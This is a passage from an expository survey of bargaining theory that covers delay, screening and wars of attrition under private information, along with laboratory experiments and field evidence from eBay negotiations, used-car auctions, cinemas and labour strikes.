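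Suppose that a bad start-up is worth 0 to its owner and 1 to the buyer, and a good one is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to the buyer, as with the cars. The discount rate is 10% a year, and news takes ten years to separate good from bad by one standard deviation. If the price were fixed at 2 and the buyer could choose only when to buy, the buyer would wait until their estimate of the probability that the start-up is good reached two thirds.

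Now let the buyer make any offer at any time. Before the belief reaches two thirds, the buyer makes lower offers, which only the owner of a bad start-up would accept. Daley and Green's conditions give these figures:

| Belief that the start-up is good | Offer | Yearly hazard rate at which the owner of a bad start-up accepts | Buyer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.11 | 0.45 | 0.067 |
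| 50% | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 67% | 2.00 | Every owner accepts at once | 0.333 |

At a belief of 40%, the buyer offers 1.11 for a start-up that will turn out to be worth 1 if the owner accepts. The buyer hopes for a refusal, because each refusal is evidence that the start-up is good. The value of this evidence exactly offsets the buyer's loss when an owner accepts. The profits in the last column are therefore the same as they would be with the price fixed at 2, and the buyer gains nothing from being able to adjust the offer to the news. The owner of a bad start-up does gain, expecting 1.11 at a belief of 40% instead of the 0.22 expected with the fixed price.

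Daley and Green take this as the real content of the Coase conjecture, that a party who can always make another offer can't profit from screening. The delay has the same cause as in the car example. If even a bad start-up were worth more to the buyer than a good one is to its owner, the two would trade immediately, however informative the news.

Competition between buyers can make matters worse by stopping trade completely. In an earlier model, in *Waiting for News in the Market for Lemons*, Daley and Green found that trade with many buyers can stop until good news restores confidence or bad news drives some owners of low-quality assets to sell. With one buyer, trade in low-quality assets continues throughout. This might explain why some start-ups design their product for a single large firm, although that leaves them with only one likely buyer.

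New information has different effects when only one side sees it. In *Bargaining with evolving private information* (Ortner, 2023), the buyer privately knows what the good is worth, and the seller privately observes changes in its own cost. Prices fall gradually at first and trade comes too late in every equilibrium, even though a well-designed procedure could avoid the loss.

### A small chance of being uninformed

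Even widely available information may not reach everyone. *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak 2022) studies two political leaders who bargain over a policy. Public sentiment favours one of them, and the supporters of that leader would punish that leader for compromising too much. If both leaders know which way sentiment leans, the other leader immediately concedes what those supporters insist on. Basak then adds a small probability that a leader doesn't know which way it leans, and this leads to a war of attrition. A leader who knows that sentiment favours the opponent can now act as if it didn't, hoping that the opponent is uninformed and will give in.

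How much this matters depends on what the bluffing leader would get by conceding. Suppose each leader is uninformed with probability 1%, both are equally patient, and sentiment is equally likely to favour either leader. Leader A's supporters insist on half the pie when sentiment favours A, and leader B's supporters insist on 90% when it favours B. By Basak's formulas, when A knows that sentiment favours B, A concedes at once 98% of the time.

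If B's supporters instead insist on 99.9%, conceding would give A only 0.1% of the pie. A 1% chance that B is uninformed and might yield half is worth more than that, so A never concedes at once. At a discount rate of 10% a month, A may keep up the bluff for up to 20 months.

In any given dispute, immediate agreement returns as the chance of being uninformed shrinks to zero. But any nonzero chance, however small, still causes delay in some disputes. Basak adds that with more than two possible states of public sentiment, immediate agreement may not return even as that chance approaches zero.

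### Paying to learn, and publishing what is known

Sorokin and Winter take the parties' information as given, but people may choose to stay ignorant. Morath's *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (2013) studies people who each wait for someone else to provide a public good. If no one has done so by a time limit, one of them may have to. They can find out beforehand what providing it would cost them, but some may prefer not to. If the time limit is short, perhaps only one person will find out. If it is long, everyone does better by knowing.

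Kim and Lee (2014), in *Information Acquisition in a War of Attrition*, let players pay to learn a fact that will determine their payoffs if neither concedes before a randomly timed deadline. When players can't prove what they have learned, they may delay conceding, or both may pay for the same information, but they also have more reason to learn. If the cost of learning is low enough, these effects cancel out, and players expect the same payoffs whether or not they can prove what they know. Kim and Lee also find that shorter deadlines may prolong the conflict.

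A mediator or a newspaper might instead publish information about the players. Basak (2024), in *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining*, finds that when each side suspects the other is committed to its demand, this helps only if the information might turn the weaker side into the stronger one. Otherwise, information about the weaker side has no effect on average, and information about the stronger side does harm.

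In the earlier example of reputational bargaining, player 1 was obstinate with probability 10% and player 2 with probability 1%, so player 2 conceded at once with probability $1-0.01/0.10=0.9$. If a report is equally likely to change player 1's probability of being obstinate to 5% or 15%, player 2 then concedes at once with probability 0.80 or 0.93. The average is 0.87, so delay becomes more common. If the report were instead equally likely to change player 2's probability of being obstinate to 0.5% or 1.5%, the average would stay at 0.9.

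Revealing information can reduce waste in other contests. Kotowski and Li (2014), in *The War of Attrition and the Revelation of Valuable Information*, give an example in which contestants have private spending limits and always revealing valuable information lowers their expected total spending. An organiser who collects that spending, such as the seller in an auction, would therefore prefer to keep the information secret. In the example, secrecy recovers almost all the revenue lost to the spending limits. In a strike or a war, nobody collects what the two sides spend, so the result is an argument for revealing the information.

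## What experiments and field data show

Different models can explain the same two-month strike. The union may be lowering its demand step by step, the firm may be holding out to prove that it can't afford more, or both may be pretending to be stubborn. The strike may also have causes that don't involve private information. One side may reject a deal it finds unfair, both may be too optimistic, or a union leader may fear losing an election after a quick settlement.

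### Why delay alone does not identify its cause

Settlement dates are weak evidence that players learn about each other during a dispute. When weak players gradually drop out and the rest look stronger, the chance of a settlement falls as the dispute goes on, but records of many disputes can show the same decline even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of all disputes have a 50% chance of ending in any given week, the rest have a 10% chance, and both sides always know which kind they are in. The share of remaining disputes that end each week would start at 30% and fall toward 10%, because the disputes with the higher chance tend to end first.

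| Week | Disputes still open at the start | Chance that an open dispute ends this week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 24% |
| 3 | 53% | 19% |
| 4 | 43% | 16% |

The chance that a dispute ends in a given week falls over time because the quick disputes end first. The negotiators know from the start whether their dispute is quick or slow, but a researcher who can't tell the two kinds apart learns more each week about which disputes are slow.

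Researchers can isolate the effect of private information most directly by changing what one side knows and keeping everything else the same, which is easiest in a laboratory. They can also change a rule, such as whether a second offer is possible, that should affect behaviour in a particular way if one side is hiding information.

### Wars of attrition in the laboratory

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of two firms in a market too small for both. They had 190 participants play 20 rounds each. Each player took in 100 points a second while both stayed in the market, and 400 once the other left. Players knew their own cost per second but not their rival's. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second, which had the same effect as discounting.

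Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A player with a cost below 100 never has a reason to leave. About 2% of players were in this position with the narrow range and 14% with the wide one. A player facing the wide range should therefore give up sooner, because an opponent who is still there is more likely to stay forever. The model's equation gives these exit times:

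| Cost per second | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 250 | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 200 | 87 seconds | 63 seconds |

Oprea and colleagues analysed the second half of each session, leaving out rounds that ended too early to test the theory. The player with the higher cost left first in 76% of cases, and the one with the lower cost in 18%. The timing of exits is stronger evidence for the theory than their order, because any rule of thumb that made players with higher costs leave sooner could produce the same order. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and contests were shorter with the wide range, as predicted.

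The experiment also tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In half of the sessions, players lost points while they shared the market, and in the rest they gave up points they could have earned by leaving. Loss aversion should make players leave sooner when they were losing points, but Oprea and colleagues found no significant difference.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that people gave up earlier than predicted. Their 282 participants competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points. In the main version, each second cost a player between 2.2 and 4.4 points, and neither player knew the other's cost. A player with a cost of 3 should, by their formula, hold out for up to 29 seconds. On average, participants were willing to hold out for about 18% less time than predicted, and the two sides together spent 21% less than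 predicted.

Collusion to save money probably doesn't explain the short fights, because participants behaved no differently whether they faced the same opponent six times in a row, as most did, or a new one each round. Risk aversion probably doesn't explain them either. It should shorten fights equally when players enter their maximum waiting time in advance, but with that procedure the shortfall was only about 8%, which could be due to chance. Seeing the losses mount may therefore have made people quit sooner. Their behaviour didn't move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds.

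It is unclear why the two experiments gave different results. One difference is that some of Oprea and colleagues' players had no reason ever to leave, which rules out all but one equilibrium. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's game has additional equilibria in which one side is more aggressive.

People also delay when no one has private information. Oprea and colleagues describe an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) in which three players each waited for someone else to provide a public good. Everyone knew everyone's costs, and the theory predicted which player would volunteer, but that player did so only 41% of the time. Some of the delay in real disputes may come from disagreement about who should give in, even when both sides have the same information.

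### Imitating stubborn players

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Participants announced demands and then decided when to concede, knowing that their opponent might be an obstinate type. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser report that participants responded to the possibility of obstinate types, as the theory predicts, but made more aggressive demands and held out longer than predicted.

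Some of the extra fighting may result from the greedier demands, which also slow concessions in the model. To test whether people concede too slowly, a researcher has to compare how much they fight with the model's prediction for the demands they actually made.

A participant who refuses 40% because it seems unfair behaves like an obstinate type, even if the experimenters counted them as flexible. Such refusals would make obstinacy more common than the experimenters intended, but they wouldn't contradict the model's account of how flexible players respond.

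### The Coase conjecture and fairness

Early experiments gave little support to the Coase conjecture. *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) reviews several in which a seller faced buyers with private values. The theory predicts lower opening prices when players are more patient or there are more rounds. Opening prices instead rose with patience in Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995) and with the number of rounds in Reynolds (2000).

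Fanning and Kloosterman suspect that fairness interfered. A seller who would hate to sell cheaply to a buyer who values the good highly may refuse to cut the price quickly, and a seller who cares only about money can profit by doing the same. They therefore designed an experiment in which the only private information was how much people cared about fairness.

In one experiment, 236 students at the University of Virginia bargained in pairs over 100 chips. One student, the proposer, offered the other, the responder, some of the chips. After each refusal, the chips lost 5% of their value and the proposer made another offer. In a second version, the proposer could make only one offer. Some responders will refuse any deal that gives them less money than the proposer gets, but the proposer doesn't know who they are. With repeated offers, the Coase conjecture predicts an almost immediate and almost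 equal division of the money, because even responders who care only about money can gain by refusing smaller shares.

The clearest test came when each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. The table shows averages for the last five matches, with earnings in units of one chip's value to the responder.

| | One offer | Repeated offers |
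|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder (chips) | 55 | 70 |
| Smallest first offer the responder would accept (chips) | 36 | 72 |
| Responder's earnings | 47 | 71 |
| Proposer's earnings | 100 | 72 |

Responders asked for twice as much when they could expect another offer as when there was only one. A simple taste for equality can't explain the difference, because responders should have insisted on equality just as strongly when there was only one offer. With repeated offers, most pairs agreed in the first round, and the average agreement gave the responder 74.7 chips.

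The participants didn't follow the theory exactly. When chips were worth the same to both players, a responder who cared only about money and expected an offer of 50 in the next round should have accepted 47.5 in the current one. Yet 57% of responders insisted on at least 50 at first, compared with 20% when there was only one offer. Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that people used rules of thumb. Proposers also needed practice. When chips were worth more to them, their average first offer rose from 47 to 71 over ten matches.

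These results support Coase's reasoning about what a refusal leads people to expect. They are weaker evidence that a shop with many customers would soon have to charge a low price. An equal division is an obvious outcome in the chip experiment, whereas fairness may make a seller resist offering a low price to a customer who values the good highly.

Fanning and Kloosterman suggest that the same mechanism explains a finding by Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2017) about TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs. When several workers did the same job for an employer in the same place, the lower-paid ones often renegotiated, and those who did got the same wage as the highest-paid worker. Workers in different locations didn't renegotiate, presumably because they didn't know what the others earned.

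### When only one side knows the size of the pie

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, let 110 participants at two California universities make offers whenever they liked. Each participant played 120 rounds. In each round, two players had ten seconds to agree on how to divide an amount between \$1 and \$6, which only one of them knew. They bargained over how much the uninformed player would receive, and if they didn't agree in time, both got nothing.

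The informed player has a reason to pretend that the pie is small. If the players always agree to split it equally, an informed player who is honest about a \$2 pie keeps \$1, while one who pretends it is \$1 pays only \$0.50 and keeps \$1.50. Honesty is worthwhile only if a deal is at least 1.5 times as likely for a \$2 pie as for a \$1 pie. Some failures to agree over small pies are therefore unavoidable.

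Camerer and colleagues derive predictions from two equilibria. In the first, the players split every pie equally. In the second, the uninformed player gets half of any pie up to \$4 but only \$2 of a larger one, so the informed player gains nothing by pretending that a \$6 pie is worth only \$4.

| Pie | Predicted deals, equal splits | Predicted deals, \$2 from large pies | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|---|
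| \$1 | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| \$2 | 43% | 60% | 48% |
| \$3 | 57% | 80% | 54% |
| \$4 | 71% | 100% | 69% |
| \$5 | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| \$6 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Deals became more common as the pie grew, but the increase was smaller than either equilibrium predicts. When the pie was \$5 or \$6, 31% of deals gave the uninformed player \$2 and 19% gave half, so both self-interest and fairness seem to have influenced the division.

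Neither equilibrium explains why 19% of negotiations over \$6 failed. Camerer and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which 10% to 20% of negotiations failed, although theory predicted that none would. Players in those experiments bargained over points that were worth more money to one player than to the other. Many negotiations failed because one player thought it fair to split the points equally and the other thought it fair to split the money equally, each preferring the rule that favoured them. Private information can explain why deals are rarer when the pie is small, but some of the failures at every size probably have other causes.

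More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. People also tend to agree just before a deadline when nothing is hidden, so this timing doesn't show that the players needed the time to learn about the pie. The experiment is more informative about failed negotiations than about costly delay, because waiting had no cost until the deadline.

Players' early moves helped predict whether they would reach agreement. A computer model that used only behaviour early in a round predicted failures to agree about as accurately as one that used only the size of the pie, and a model that used both was more accurate than either. When opening demands were \$1 higher, the chance of agreement was about 5 percentage points lower. This doesn't prove that high demands caused the failures, since stubborn people may both demand more and concede less.

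Camerer and colleagues report that when both sides have private values, bargainers who meet face to face or exchange messages usually reach deals more often than theory predicts, but that the main predictions hold up well when each player can make only one offer. In Comola and Fafchamps's laboratory market (*Experimental Evidence on Semistructured Bargaining with Private Information*), unrestricted bargaining produced twice the proportion of deals that a sealed-bid auction did. Participants tried to reveal their information through gradual bidding.

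### Negotiations on eBay

Laboratory rounds last seconds or minutes and involve small sums, whereas the eBay data show how people bargain when they really want to buy or sell something. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* found immediate agreement in only a third of negotiations. Backus and Tadelis report an even lower figure, about 17%, for agreements reached directly after the buyer's first offer.

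Private information can account for the delays and failures, but other patterns are harder to explain. Negotiators concede gradually and tend to answer large concessions with large ones. In Abreu and Gul's model, a partial concession reveals that a negotiator is flexible, which amounts to surrender, so nobody should make one. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis also found that negotiators like to make and accept offers halfway between the two latest ones. If a seller asks for \$100 and a buyer offers \$60, for example, \$80 is a popular next offer. They conclude that social norms affect whether negotiations succeed.

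*Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a preference for splitting the difference in seven settings, including housing, injury claims, rickshaw rides and international tariffs. It also shows that splitting the difference can be an equilibrium when both sides have private information, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people are trying to be fair. Even with a fairness norm, people would still have a reason to hide their values. If the seller asks \$100, a buyer who opens at \$40 instead of \$60 moves the halfway point from \$80 to \$70.

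Fong and Waisman used the eBay data to estimate how one side's delay in replying affects the other side's next move. Their sample covered 5.9 million listings from 2012 and 2013, according to Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts*. The longer a buyer takes to reply, the more likely the seller is to accept the buyer's offer, but the negotiation is more likely to fail the longer the seller takes.

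Both results are consistent with delay acting as a signal. A slow buyer seems less eager, so the seller expects to gain little by holding out. A slow seller seems to value the item highly, so the buyer expects little from another offer. The results could also arise because circumstances change while people wait. The seller may become more willing to accept because no other buyer has appeared, or the buyer may find the item elsewhere. But Fong and Waisman found effects even for short delays, when such changes are less likely.

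A slow reply can also reveal indecision, the opposite of what a seller who waits to look tough wants to convey. ChannelX's *How to get better deals in eBay 'best offer' bargaining?* (2025) reports research on how long eBay sellers take to reject an offer, which found that buyers were less likely to make another offer after a slow rejection. But a slow rejection could mean that the offer was very close to what the seller wanted, presumably because close decisions take longer. If so, some buyers give up just when a slightly higher offer would succeed.

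On 23 May 2016, eBay Germany began letting people who bargained on desktop computers attach messages to their offers, but not people who used mobile devices. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared how the two groups' results changed. Among people who used messages because of the new rule, negotiations failed 14% less often. A failure rate of 50%, for example, would fall to 43%.

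The messages had an effect, which suggests that they were not meaningless, but they may have helped by making people friendlier as well as by conveying information. People began sending messages at once, while the improvement took longer. Backus and colleagues' analysis of the texts suggests that regular users were learning from experience, which would be hard to explain if messages only made people friendlier.

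The evidence on round asking prices is harder to interpret. Items listed at multiples of \$100 attract lower offers but are more likely to sell, which may be because eager sellers choose round prices. But sellers might also choose round prices because they don't know what the item is worth. Buyers might then offer less in the hope of finding a bargain, even if the seller is in no hurry. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what sellers were willing to accept when they chose the price.

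### Used cars, cinemas and strikes

IACM's *Two new large datasets on real-world negotiations, freely available for research* describes Bradley Larsen's data on wholesale used cars, which contain more than 250,000 records from 2007 to 2010. Each car first goes to an auction with a secret reserve price, below which the seller doesn't have to sell. The two sides may then bargain, and the data include every offer. The reserve price gives researchers evidence of the seller's value from before the bargaining began. It probably overstates the lowest price the seller would accept, since a seller who expects to bargain later has little reason to set it that low.

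Researchers can study wars of attrition using outside events that make fighting more costly in some places than in others. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, studied American cinemas from 1949 to 1955, when television was drawing away their audiences. Television spread faster in some places than in others, so the drop in demand for cinemas also varied. Takahashi used this variation, along with the number of local competitors and other market conditions, to estimate the cinemas' payoffs. A cinema might have closed late because it was still profitable or because its owner was waiting for a rival to leave, and the payoff estimates help distinguish these explanations.

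Suppose a union is on strike against a firm and doesn't know how profitable the firm is. If the union gradually lowers its wage demand, more profitable firms settle early at high wages and less profitable ones settle later at lower wages, so longer strikes should end in lower wages. The same should happen if a firm endures a strike to prove that it can't pay more. A war of attrition in which each side holds out for a fixed wage doesn't predict this steady decline, because the final wage can only be one of the two. In 1989, Kennan and Wilson compared models of this kind with strike data.

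Long strikes could be linked to low wages even if firms had no private information. In a recession, a firm may have large unsold stocks and lose little from a strike, and it may also pay lower wages because everyone can see that business is bad. A better comparison is between firms that looked equally profitable to their unions when the strike began. If later accounts show that those with longer strikes were less profitable, private information becomes a more plausible explanation.

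Counting only strikes also understates how often negotiations run into trouble. In Cramton and Tracy's 1992 model, a union can instead hold out, working under the expired contract while talks continue. The signalling theory predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations, so the low frequency of strikes is weaker evidence against it if holdouts also count as disputes. However, a holdout usually costs both sides less than a strike, so it takes longer to reveal private information credibly.
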